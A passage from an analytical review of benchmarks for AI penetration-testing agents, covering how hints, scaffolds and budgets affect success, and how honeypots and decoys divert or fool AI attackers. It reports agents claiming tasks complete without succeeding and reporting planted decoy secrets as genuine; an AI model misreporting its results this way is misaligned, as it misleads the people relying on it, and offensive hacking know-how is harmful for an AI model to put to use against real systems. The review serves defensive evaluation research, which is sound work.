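
In all of these experiments, evaluators had largely chosen the target before the agent started. AutoPenBench gives the agent a range containing a vulnerable machine, Yu and colleagues pointed it at a vulnerable application, and Liang and colleagues gave it a particular project. The experiments measured how much it helps an agent to know a system's weakness. Other researchers varied what agents knew about location, though none completely separated the effect of knowing which system to attack from the effect of knowing how to attack it.

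*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of model and scaffold, including GPT-5.5 with Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code, at three levels of information. In the web tasks, the agent gets only the application's address at the first level. The second level adds the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and the third adds the type of flaw on each. GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the 110 vulnerabilities with only the application's address and 33.0% with both hints.

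Most agents did much better when they were told which pages were vulnerable, with gains of up to 22 points. Also telling them the type of flaw had a smaller and less consistent effect. This suggests that agents often failed because they never reached the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities that were two interactions (such as clicks or logins) away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away.

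Liu, Dai and colleagues also tested agents in eight simulated company networks with different levels of hints. At the lowest level, the agent received only an entry point. The next level added a map of the network, and the highest also disclosed specific weaknesses, such as known flaws or the location of leaked passwords. The map helped several agents very little. The full set of hints raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%.

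A map lets the agent skip much of the search for hosts, but it doesn't show which ones are worth attacking. Only 43 of the 156 hosts in these networks are on the planned routes of attack. The researchers explain that even with hints, agents had to match them to particular hosts, find a path to each host and combine several steps. A list of weaknesses can also help an agent choose targets, because it can look for hosts running a program it knows to be flawed. The 15-point increase therefore combines the benefit of knowing which hosts to attack with that of knowing how to attack them. An evaluator could separate the two by naming the hosts on the route without describing their flaws.

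Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran a small experiment close to this. Their agent, ARTEMIS, had missed four vulnerabilities that human testers found on a university's network. They reran it on each one with five levels of hints, from detailed guidance to just the host's name, and allowed up to two hours per level. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints and one with only the host's name.

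Even when the agent knew the right host, with few hints it often reported less serious flaws there and never found the important one. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble recognising vulnerabilities than exploiting them, since it found each of the four at least once with some level of help.

This evidence is thin. The agent had only one trial for each combination of vulnerability and hint level, and more information didn't always help. According to the table of results, it found a flaw that gave access to a remote console when it had only the host's name, but missed it with the most detailed hints. According to the study's text, however, it succeeded with the medium and most detailed hints. The researchers also selected these vulnerabilities because the agent had missed them once, so it might have found some on a second attempt without hints, which they did not test.

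### Scaffolds, effort and memory

How much an agent's performance drops when a hint is withheld depends partly on its scaffold. An agent built to expect an entry point may fail without one, even if the underlying model could have found it. Mai and colleagues diagnosed this problem in VulnBot. But TermiAgent, which they designed to start from only an address or address range, still solved a third to nearly half fewer targets without the hint, so a poor fit between scaffold and instructions can't explain the whole effect.

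Liang and colleagues provide a clearer comparison, since they also gave the end-to-end tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the same model as their own system, AgentXploit. Codex succeeded in 38.4% of tasks and AgentXploit in 59.3%. Part of the difference came from how much text each system used per task, since Codex's success rate rose to 46.3% when the researchers let it use as much as AgentXploit.

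Codex often stopped before using its full allowance. In 92 of its 216 runs with the standard limit, it declared the work complete without having succeeded, and in 88 of those it had allowance left. An agent without a description of the flaw has less to check its results against, and may mistake a minor finding for the intended one. The results of an experiment with a fixed budget may therefore not distinguish an agent that cannot find a flaw from one that stops looking or runs out of time. Liu, Dai and colleagues limited agents to 150 steps in the web tasks and 500 in the networks, and acknowledge that longer budgets might raise the scores.

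Withholding a hint also has less effect if the model already knows the answer. In Mai and colleagues' tests with the original instructions, AutoPenBench's own agent solved 22 of the 33 targets with GPT-5 and 10 with DeepSeek-V3. They suspect that GPT-5 had learned from the benchmark's published solutions during training. They didn't include GPT-5 in the rerun with shorter instructions. If it had done well there, it would have been hard to tell whether it was good at reconnaissance or remembered the targets.

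Wang and colleagues likewise warn that agents may know about flaws in older versions of software. One way to check is to disguise the target, as Liang and colleagues did in 20 of their tasks by renaming functions and variables, removing comments and moving the vulnerable files. Their system still found the intended route in 68.3% of runs, down from 71.7%, so it did not depend much on recognising the original names and layout. The model may still have remembered the flaws themselves.

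### Newer models

The experiments use models from different periods. Gioacchini and colleagues' results date from 2024. Mai and colleagues' rerun with shorter instructions used two models that were already well behind the best when it was published. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The strongest system in AgentCyberRange was GPT-5.5.

The most recent results come from *ProtoArena* (2026), a benchmark from October 2026 on flaws in the way software components communicate. At its first level of information, the prompt explains how the flaw works and guides the agent step by step. At the second, the agent still knows the mechanism and the layout of the system, but has to work out the procedure. At the third, it must explore the system from outside to achieve a given effect. All five models did much worse with less information:

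| Model | Success with full guidance | Points lost without the procedure | Further points lost without the mechanism and layout | Success when exploring from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 13.8 | 22.5 | 12.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 12.5 | 16.2 | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.0% | 11.2 | 12.5 | 11.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 32.5% | 8.7 | 12.5 | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26.3% | 5.0 | 12.5 | 8.8% |

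Every model lost more points when it had to discover the mechanism and layout than when it had to work out the procedure. Since the experiment withheld the mechanism and layout together, the results don't show how much of the larger loss came from not knowing where to attack.

Hints also widened the gaps between models' scores. Claude Opus 4.8 led the next model by 11 points with full guidance and by about one point without it. A benchmark that gives agents a lot of help may therefore rank them by how well they use instructions, and show little about which would do best alone. None of these experiments includes the stronger models available by December 2026.

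## Experiments with many hosts and harmless services

Even without hints, an agent can easily choose its target if nothing else is on the network. Some evaluators have therefore added harmless services for the agent to rule out, or so many vulnerable ones that it has to divide its effort. TermiBench puts benign services on the same host as a vulnerable one, PACEbench mixes vulnerable applications with patched ones, and CTFExplorer runs 40 vulnerable web services at once. The results are weaker evidence of the expected drop in performance than the researchers suggest.

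### TermiBench

Mai and colleagues built TermiBench from 30 published flaws in 25 open-source services, all of which let an attacker run code remotely. The benchmark has 510 hosts, each with exactly one vulnerable service. Thirty hosts run nothing else, and the other 480 are split equally among those with one, three, five or seven additional benign services. The researchers drew the benign services at random from the 14 applications that appeared most often in internet-wide scans. They stopped at seven because, according to the scans, the vast majority of home computing environments run no more than that. Even the busiest hosts may therefore be simpler than a company server.

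The agent starts with only a range of addresses. It succeeds if it obtains a shell, an interactive session in which it can run commands on the host. Mai and colleagues tested agents on 230 hosts, made up of all 30 with a single service and a random 50 from each of the other levels. Each agent had five attempts at every host and needed to succeed only once.

| Agent | Model | 1 service | 2 services | 4 services | 6 services | 8 services |
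|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent | GPT-5 | 30% | 42% | 42% | 34% | 46% |
| TermiAgent | DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 62% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| TermiAgent | Qwen3-30B | 40% | 40% | 42% | 58% | 72% |
| TermiAgent | Qwen3-8B | 47% | 52% | 34% | 60% | 48% |
| VulnBot | GPT-5 | 3% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VulnBot | DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| VulnBot | Qwen3-30B | 3% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
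| VulnBot | Qwen3-8B | 7% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The TermiAgent row for Qwen3-8B probably contains an error. Its published counts add up to 111 hosts, but the published total is 131. The two would match if the figure for four services were 74% instead of 34%.)

VulnBot did worse as the number of services grew. Across the four models, it compromised 5% of the hosts with one or two services, 2.5% of those with four, and 1.5% of those with six or eight. Mai and colleagues conclude that VulnBot cannot cope when it has many benign services to rule out. The decline fits that explanation but is based on only 27 successes. VulnBot also failed on 95% of the hosts that had no benign services, so trouble choosing between services can explain only a small part of its failures. The researchers found another cause with GPT-5, which wrote long compound commands that VulnBot's software could not run.

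PentestGPT, an earlier system, normally relies on a person to carry out its instructions. An automated version compromised no hosts with any of the four models. In more than half of its attempts, it issued a scanning command without filling in the target's address, so it failed before it found any services to choose from.

TermiAgent's success rate did not consistently fall as the number of services on a host increased. With DeepSeek-V3, it fell from 62% on hosts with two services to 48% on hosts with eight, but with Qwen3-30B it rose from 40% to 72%. A harmless service should not make a host easier to break into, unless the service has a weakness that the researchers overlooked.

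Part of the variation may come from the way Mai and colleagues selected the hosts. The single-service group contains each flaw once, but a random sample of 50 may contain more of the easy flaws at one level than at another. If an agent could break into half of the 120 hosts at each level, its success rates in two random samples of 50 could still easily differ by up to 15 percentage points. This would be enough to explain DeepSeek-V3's 14-point decline, but not Qwen3-30B's 32-point rise. All the models faced the same hosts, so if the sample with eight services had simply been easier, DeepSeek-V3 should have improved too. Testing the same flaws at every level would have removed this uncertainty.

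TermiAgent's scaffold better explains the lack of a consistent decline. It stores what the agent learns in a tree that branches from the host to its services, and from each service to possible attacks. While the agent works on one service, the model receives only the notes on that branch, so output from seven other services does not fill its prompt. The scaffold can also rank branches by how likely each service is to be vulnerable and how good the available exploits are, so it does some of the target selection that the benchmark is supposed to test in the agent.

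The differences between models are consistent with this. TermiAgent compromised 137 of the 230 hosts with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 91 with GPT-5. The Qwen3 model is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. (Mai and colleagues write that TermiAgent succeeded on more than half of the hosts with every model they selected, but GPT-5's share was 40%.) GPT-5 refused to cooperate in only 11 of 1,150 attempts, so refusals do not explain its lower score.

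To measure the value of the tree, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B the whole tree at every step instead of just the relevant branch. The agent then failed on 79 of the 118 hosts it had compromised before. Mai and colleagues point out that hosts with eight services accounted for the most losses, nearly 20, and infer that selective memory is critical when there are many services. But the agent had also had the most successes on those hosts. It lost about half of its 36 successes there, compared with nearly three quarters of its 82 successes on hosts with fewer services. Selective memory clearly helped, but this experiment does not show that it helped more when there were more services.

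TermiAgent also has a large collection of ready-made exploits. These help it break in and may help it choose targets, since it can easily rule out a service with no matching exploit. Without the exploits that the researchers had packaged from public code repositories, the agent compromised 83 hosts instead of 118. The researchers did not test whether the agent had become worse at finding the vulnerable service or only at exploiting it.

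Harmless services can slow an agent down without making it fail. On 18 hosts that both systems compromised, TermiAgent's fastest successes took an average of 12 minutes and VulnBot's took 63. On 12 capture-the-flag targets that both solved, TermiAgent took about 20 minutes and VulnBot about 18. The two sets contain different flaws, which may explain some of the difference, but the results suggest that harmless services slowed VulnBot even when it succeeded.

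An agent with enough time can try every service. If a host has eight services and the agent tries them in random order, it needs 4.5 attempts on average, and eight at most, to reach the vulnerable one. TermiBench therefore tests a limited form of target choice. The agent has to find the right service on a host, but every host has a vulnerable service, so it never has to recognise that a host is not worth attacking. The test ends when the agent gets a shell, before it would have to choose where to go next.

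### PACEbench

PACEbench, by Liu and colleagues, includes 17 tasks with a single vulnerable application and seven mixed tasks, in which the agent faces several web applications and has to exploit as many as it can. The harmless applications are up-to-date installations of Gitea, which stores program code, and WordPress, which publishes websites. The paper calls the applications hosts, but its appendix describes them as services on different ports.

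The agent has five attempts at each task. Its scaffold, PACEagent, separates the work into reconnaissance, analysis and exploitation. The published scores correspond to these numbers of exploited flaws:

| Model | Isolated flaws, out of 17 | Flaws in mixed tasks, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 0 |
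| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was thus 41% on isolated flaws and 26% in the mixed tasks. Liu and colleagues write that benign hosts severely degraded the agents' reconnaissance and targeting. The list of what each task contains does not support this:

| Mixed task | Vulnerable applications | Harmless applications |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 2 |
| BK | 3 | 2 |
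| BN_1 to BN_5 | 3 in each | 0 |

Of the 19 flaws, 15 are in tasks with no harmless applications. One of these tasks is BN_4, which the researchers use as their example. They report that several models could exploit a certain file-upload flaw in isolation, but that none could when it was "blended with benign hosts" in BN_4. According to the appendix, however, BN_4 contains three applications, all vulnerable. If the appendix is right, the example shows that agents can do worse when several vulnerable applications run side by side, even without harmless ones.

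The totals support the same conclusion. Even if all five of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successes in the mixed tasks came from tasks without harmless applications, it would have exploited 5 of the 15 flaws in those tasks, or 33%, which is still below its 41% in isolation. The gap is small, though, and may partly reflect the choice of flaws, since two of the 17 tested in isolation do not appear in the mixed tasks.

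Several other features of the mixed tasks could have lowered the scores. An agent could take up to 80 steps on an isolated flaw and up to 150 on a mixed task, which is 50 per flaw when there are three. Because the agent does not know how many flaws there are, it may also stop after capturing one flag. Longer tasks also produce more text, and Liu and colleagues report that the DeepSeek and Qwen models often ran out of room for it. Qwen3-32B could hold 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, compared with 200,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

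The benchmark does include two tasks that could provide a fair test. BN_1 and BK have the same three vulnerable applications and the same step limit, but BK adds two harmless applications, Gitea and WordPress. A lower score on BK would be evidence that harmless applications hinder models. However, the published results for individual tasks show only whether a model succeeded completely, partly or not at all, so a model that captured two flags in BN_1 and one in BK would appear as a partial success in both.

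B1 allows a similar comparison because its one flaw is also among the isolated tasks. But human practitioners had their highest pass rate on it, 87%, and agents had 150 steps for it instead of 80. Both facts make it less likely that two harmless applications would cause a failure.

A comparison of scaffolds also suggests that agents struggled with more than finding the vulnerable applications. Liu and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with PACEagent, which has a separate reconnaissance phase, and with CAI, another scaffold for hacking agents. The model exploited about three more isolated flaws with PACEagent than with CAI (a score 0.18 higher), but only one more flaw in the mixed tasks (0.05 higher). If the reconnaissance phase were especially useful for choosing targets, the larger gain should have come in the mixed tasks.

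PACEbench also has five tasks in which the agent can reach some applications only by breaking into others first. These tasks use almost the same sets of flaws as BN_1 to BN_5. The researchers write that performance dropped further in these tasks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.267, almost the same as its 0.263 in the mixed tasks. Claude completed parts of the routes, and no model completed a whole route without difficulty. In one task, agents broke into the first server but failed to move on through the internal network.

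### CTFExplorer

In *CyberExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) put 40 web challenges from earlier hacking competitions on one virtual machine. They released the benchmark in February 2026 and later renamed it CTFExplorer. Each challenge runs as a separate service on its own port and has one flag. The agent does not know what the services are or where their weaknesses lie.

Every service is vulnerable, so the agent cannot choose a wrong target. The system diagram includes harmless websites as noise, but the benchmark description lists only the 40 challenges, and the results cover 40 services. An agent that abandons a service therefore always leaves a flaw unexploited, whereas in a real network abandoning a target is often the right decision.

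The scaffold also makes most of the decisions about where to direct effort. It scans the machine, queues every service it finds, and assigns each one a team of up to seven agents, which work one after another. Each agent has a budget of $0.30, which it can extend up to four times by making a good case for continuing. When an agent stops, a supervising model summarises its results and gives the next agent a more specific task. After three failures, a critic model starts suggesting changes of approach. The scaffold can declare a service a dead end if repeated attempts produce no finding of at least medium severity.

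Each service has its own budget, so an agent that gives up early on one does not gain time for another. An intruder with limited time would constantly have to trade time on one service against time on others.

The results measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of submitted flags that are correct, and recall is the share of all 40 flags that the agent captured. The last column shows how many services the scaffold recorded as "solved":

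| Model | Different flags submitted | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | Services recorded as solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 22.5% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 9 | 82% | 22.5% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 15% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 37 |
| Qwen 3 | 17 | 3 | 18% | 7.5% | 20 |

Rani and colleagues state the last figure for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. For the other three models, it can be calculated from the paper's average numbers of interaction rounds for solved services, dead ends and all services together. The average costs give the same counts.

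The gap between solved services and correct flags is large for every model except Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V3 "solved" 37 services but produced five correct flags. Since each service has one flag, at least 32 of the 37 were not solved. The paper does not explain the gap. DeepSeek V3 submitted only eight different flags, so it may have submitted the same false flags for many services and then stopped working on them.

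This changes what can be learned about giving up from traces, the records of the agents' actions. Rani and colleagues found that dead ends took between 2.6 and 4.6 times as many rounds as solved services, and cost up to 5.1 times as much. They conclude that agents fail mainly because they persist too long with wrong ideas. For most models, however, the comparison is largely between services the agent wrongly considered finished and services where it kept trying. The comparison is most reliable for Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 18 rounds on solved services and 57 on dead ends.

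Even there, a large difference is unsurprising, because a successful agent stops as soon as it has the flag, while an unsuccessful one continues until it gives up or reaches a limit. To show that agents persist too long, the researchers would need to know how often further effort succeeds. In one of their own examples, five GPT-5.2 agents failed on the same service before a sixth captured the flag, at a total cost of about $4. If the scaffold had stopped after three agents, it would have missed that flag.

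The rule for declaring dead ends may also explain some of the difference in cost between models. Claude Opus 4.5 reported an average of 16 findings on each service it failed to solve. Gemini 3 Pro reported findings on only about one of its 24 unsolved services, so the scaffold could stop it sooner. Gemini captured as many correct flags as Claude for $0.66 per service, compared with $4.52. Part of this gap reflects Claude's higher price. The rest may have arisen because the rule stopped Gemini for reporting little, and not because Gemini was better at recognising hopeless cases. A long list of findings is also weak evidence that an agent was close to breaking in, because another model extracted the findings from the logs and rated their severity.

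The researchers also varied the budget per agent and the number of agents per service. By the scaffold's count, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 10 services with $0.15 per agent and up to ten agents, 10 with $0.30 and seven agents, and 15 with $1 and four agents. GPT-5.2 solved 25, 22 and 24 in the same settings. Rani and colleagues infer that larger budgets do not reliably help and that early reasoning matters more. But GPT-5.2's 22 "solved" services in the $0.30 setting yielded only six correct flags, so its solved counts are a poor measure of how many services it broke into.

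The 40 services are independent, so they don't test whether an agent will attack one service to reach another. Rani and colleagues examined this in a separate case study, using a practice machine with a file-transfer service and a web server, where access to the first makes it possible to attack the second. None of the three models they tested completed the attack, though Claude Opus 4.5 followed the intended order most closely. The scaffold normally confines each agent to one service, which makes it harder to notice when a service with little value of its own can be used to attack another.

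### Measuring discovery and prioritisation

To study target choice, an evaluator can report two measures alongside the number of captured flags. Coverage is the share of vulnerable services that the agent attacked, and target precision is the share of attacked services that were vulnerable.

An invented example shows how the three measures can disagree. A network has 20 services, of which five are vulnerable.

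| Agent | Services attacked | Vulnerable services among them | Flags captured | Coverage | Target precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 2 | 100% | 25% |
| C | 10 | 4 | 4 | 80% | 40% |

Agent C captures the most flags, B has the best coverage, and A has the best target precision. An intruder who needs one foothold and wants to avoid notice would prefer A, because it makes only one attack on a harmless service. A company that wants to find every weakness might prefer B, even though B is the worst at exploiting what it reaches.

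Rani and colleagues report precision as the share of submitted flags that are correct, so an agent can score 100% by submitting one correct flag after wasting hours on other services. Precision in choosing targets would always be 100% in their benchmark, because all the services are vulnerable.

The choice of main measure can reverse a ranking of real results. Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub's *CyberExplorer* (2026), a leaderboard page, ranks five models by how many flags they "found", whether or not the flags were correct. Qwen 3 comes first with 42.5%, although 14 of its 17 flags were false and its recall was the lowest.

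These measures also ignore the order in which an agent attacks services. If five of 20 services are vulnerable, an agent that picks at random reaches its first vulnerable one on attempt 3.5 on average. An agent that regularly reaches one on its first or second attempt is prioritising well, even if it later tries every service and ends up with the same coverage and target precision as a random agent. TermiBench would suit a measure of attack order because each host has a single right answer, but its main results cover only whether the agent got in and how long the fastest successes took.

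The time an agent takes to reach its first flag is a poor measure of how well it chooses targets. Rani and colleagues report that Qwen 3 reached its first flag in one second and Gemini 3 Pro took 29 seconds, yet Gemini captured three times as many correct flags. The scaffold explores several services in parallel, so an early flag may only mean that an easy service was near the front of the queue.

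### The models tested

The published results for all three benchmarks come from models released in 2025 or earlier, which are far behind the best available in December 2026. Mai and colleagues used GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and five sizes of Qwen3. Liu and colleagues mostly chose smaller, cheaper models, and left out Claude 4 because it cost more and did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a preliminary comparison. The strongest models in the February 2026 results for CTFExplorer were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

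AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since tested Anthropic's more capable Mythos Preview on its own capture-the-flag tasks and simulated multi-step attacks. Those tests differ from TermiBench and PACEbench, so they do not show how well the model would separate vulnerable services from harmless ones in either benchmark.

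## Experiments with deliberate decoys

A decoy can let an agent log in and find files or a password, so the break-in seems to have succeeded. The agent can avoid the trap only by doubting evidence that it would normally treat as proof of progress. The tests with benign services never required this, because those services only wasted the agent's effort and nothing in them imitated a successful break-in.

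Apparent success can be very misleading when a network contains many decoys. Suppose a network has 12 genuine vulnerable hosts and eight decoys, and the agent is skilled enough to break into only four of the genuine hosts. If all eight decoys also let it in and it accepts every break-in as real, it will count 12 successes, three times the true number.

### Dividing a budget between genuine hosts and honeypots

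The host numbers in that example come from an experiment at Pennsylvania State University, described in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers set up 12 genuine vulnerable machines and eight honeypots. Their agent used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, and could spend between $1 and $5 per run on it. The agent had to confirm as many genuine hosts as possible by gaining access to them.

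The researchers compared three ways of allocating the money. Under the guided policy, a formula gives each host a score, and the agent attacks the host with the highest one. The score rises with the estimated likelihood that the host is genuine and with the severity of its flaw, and falls with the amount already spent on it. After a break-in, a second check decides whether the host is real. The even split gives every host the same budget, and the random policy picks a host at random for each attempt. Each policy had three runs at every budget:

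| Budget | Genuine hosts confirmed, guided policy | Even split | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| $3 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| $4 | 2.66 | 2.33 | 1.66 |
| $5 | 3.66 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

At $1, each policy confirmed one host in three runs. The agent could afford so few attempts that its choice of targets hardly mattered. At $5, the guided policy confirmed 11 hosts in three runs, compared with nine for the even split and seven for random choice. This ranking is plausible, but a few lucky or unlucky break-ins could change it.

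Avoiding honeypots was not the main reason the guided policy did better. With a $5 budget, it spent 18 cents on them on average, compared with 23 cents for the even split and 20 cents for random choice. The five cents it saved over the even split would not have paid for another break-in, since it spent about $1.37 for each host it confirmed. Most of the money probably went on genuine hosts that the agent could not break into.

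The researchers also removed parts of the guided policy one at a time, again with a budget of $5. Without evidence before entry about which hosts were genuine, the agent confirmed 3.33 hosts, only slightly fewer, though it spent 61 cents on honeypots. Without the check after entry, it confirmed 2.66. Without the penalty for money already spent on a host, it confirmed only 0.33, because it had no reason to leave a host that ranked highly but resisted attack. This is an extreme case, and any rule for moving on might have prevented most of the loss, but it suggests that deciding when to abandon a host mattered more here than identifying honeypots.

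Severity alone was a poor guide to which hosts were genuine. Xie and colleagues compared ways of ranking the 16 hosts that passed the first check, 12 of which were genuine. A random order puts an average of 2.25 genuine hosts in the first three places and 3.75 in the first five. Ranking by severity did worse, with 1.88 and 3.00, so the honeypots in this pool must have had apparent flaws with relatively high severity scores. An agent that went for the most serious flaw would have tended to choose honeypots. Ranking by estimated genuineness put three genuine hosts in the first three places and 4.5 in the first five. Only four honeypots were left in the pool, so the result depends heavily on which ones they were.

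The experiment covers only part of target choice, because the researchers had found the hosts and discarded those without flaws before the agent started. They estimate that scanning 1,000 machines without useful flaws would add $2 to $3 to the cost, about half of the largest budget they tested.

The formula also determined the choices that a test of an agent's judgement would leave to the model. o3-mini carried out the attacks, but the results don't show which hosts it would have picked itself. An additional policy that gave the model the same evidence and let it choose freely could have tested this.

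Two features of the test network limit the results further. The agent could break into at most four of the 12 genuine hosts, so the guided policy was already close to the maximum at $5. The honeypots also had different network settings from the genuine hosts, which made the fakes easy to identify after entry. The second check classified all 16 hosts in its own test correctly, but would probably do worse on a network without that difference.

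### Diverting a working attack

A defender can also let an agent choose the right target and then switch it for a copy. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested such a defence in November 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reads a web application's source code and plans decoys for the application. When the system identifies a visitor as an attacker, it sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. A more elaborate version uses additional rules to identify attackers and a model to add decoys during the attack.

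The researchers tested two attackers. One was Claude Opus 4.8 itself. The other was ARTEX, an open-source attack framework released in July 2026, which criminals and spies were using in real intrusions by late August. It ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both attacked the 40 tasks of CVE-Bench, and ARTEX also attacked 20 new tasks that had played no part in the design of the defence. Each agent made one counted attempt per task in each condition:

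| Attacker and tasks | Real targets compromised without decoys | With prepared decoys | With the more elaborate version | Exploits that worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 | 14 with prepared decoys, 21 with the elaborate version |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 | 12 with prepared decoys, 14 with the elaborate version |

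(Roh and colleagues discarded some runs. On the 40 CVE-Bench tasks with prepared decoys, ARTEX had only 31 valid runs, but it did not compromise the real target in any of the discarded ones either.)

The last column shows that ARTEX often found and correctly exploited a flaw, but on the copy. On the new tasks it did this almost as often as it had compromised the real application without decoys, so the defence mostly redirected the attacks to the copy. With prepared decoys, the system identified ARTEX after a median of 27 seconds on the CVE-Bench tasks and 20 seconds on the new ones. The main remaining danger is during that interval. In two of the 31 valid CVE-Bench runs, malicious requests reached the real application before ARTEX was diverted, though they did no harm.

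Planning the decoys cost a median of $2.00 to $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes. The elaborate version of the defence cost a further $1.80 to $1.90 per attack and was not clearly better than the prepared decoys. The defender must also run a second, isolated copy of every protected application.

The system could also harm ordinary users, because anyone it diverts to the copy by mistake stays there. Roh and colleagues checked for such mistakes with a program that followed links through each application. The system never diverted the program in 117 runs, but this is a weak test of how it would treat real users, because the program didn't log in, search or upload anything.

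The comparison also leaves out a simpler defence, blocking an attacker as soon as the system identifies it, which might have protected the real applications equally well. A real attacker could try to return under a new identity, which neither agent did. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are weaker evidence than those for ARTEX, because the researchers developed the decoys on the same tasks and used observations of that model's behaviour.

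The experiment tests whether the agents question their own success. It doesn't test how they choose between hosts, because both received the address of the application. Their instructions warned them to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs against decoys. ARTEX reported one as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In 20 of those 30, it had no working exploit on either copy, so a decoy alone produced the false result. The agents differ in model, scaffold and how the researchers collected their answers, so the reason for the difference in results is unclear.

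### Attackers that follow fixed rules

Decoys can look much more effective against programs that can't assess whether what they find is real. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) analysed two leading entries in a competition to defend a small simulated network. The defenders had learned by trial and error which actions to take, including when to add decoy services to a host. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have immediately given the attacker full control of a host. But in many cases, exploits that gave only ordinary user access then succeeded more often, so the figure overstates the protection.

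The attackers in this simulation followed fixed rules. When an attack on a service failed, they learned nothing from it and tended to repeat it. Even without decoys, about 40% of their scans for services covered hosts they had already scanned, and 40% to 45% of their attempts to gain full control of a host came after they already had it. The 94% result is therefore weak evidence about how an agent that can interpret a failure and try something else would behave.

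Language-model agents have often got past fixed decoys. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 15 CVE-Bench tasks, with three attempts at each. Without a defence, the models exploited the real target in 29 of the 60 model-task pairs. With 13 fixed deceptions in place, the number was still 29. It fell to zero only with a system that kept generating new decoy material in response to the agent's actions.

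A responsive decoy had a more modest effect in a smaller test. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested eight penetration-testing agents on an application with one real flaw and a separate decoy. Success against the real flaw fell from 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) to 38 (79.2%), and two of the agents accounted for six of the eight lost successes. With a fixed decoy, the agents succeeded in 44 runs.

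An agent may also never engage with a decoy. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, placed several decoys beside a real leak of a secret key. In both runs, a small model used the real key, stole the records and never touched a decoy. Ghifiardi then ran a different small model 20 times in each of three conditions. It stole the records in every run with the leak open and in none with the leak closed, whether or not a decoy was present. The decoy helped only by identifying the attacker, which it did in 19 of 20 runs.

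### Scoring a decoy test

An evaluator can't tell from the number of real targets compromised whether an agent failed because of the decoys or because it lacked skill. The evaluator can learn more by also measuring how much effort the agent spent on decoys, how many real hosts it wrongly rejected, and how often it falsely reported success.

The share of effort an agent spends on decoys can be a more sensitive measure of their effect than its success rate. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of 30 with them. This is weak evidence that decoys prevent theft, because the attacker rarely succeeded even without them. But the decoys had a large effect on its effort, with about 90% of its commands in those trials going to deceptive resources. Evaluators should compare such figures with the share expected from random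 choice. If 8 of a network's 20 hosts are decoys, random choice sends about 40% of attempts to them, so an agent that spends 40% of its effort there has shown no ability to avoid them.

A low figure can also mislead. Ghifiardi's first agent put no effort into the decoys because it found something better first, so it never had to judge whether they were real. Evaluators should record whether the agent saw the decoys it avoided.

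An agent that calls every host fake wastes no effort on decoys and never reports a false success, but it is useless as an intruder. Evaluators therefore need to count the genuine hosts an agent rejects, as Xie and colleagues do. Their screening before entry rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the genuine hosts, while two simpler methods each rejected three honeypots and one genuine host.

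Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found that agents varied widely in how often they mistook a genuine service for a decoy. Their own agent, when given background knowledge about honeypots, identified 97% of the decoys and called a genuine service fake in 0.7% of its verdicts. Without that knowledge, it identified 19% of the decoys and was wrong about the genuine service in 4.9% of its verdicts. Two other agents wrongly rejected the genuine service in about 19% of their verdicts. One of these, PentestGPT, gave no verdict in 43 of 144 cases. Leaving out those cases makes PentestGPT look better than it was, since an agent that can't decide whether a host is genuine may also fail to attack it. All these error rates come from a single kind of genuine service.

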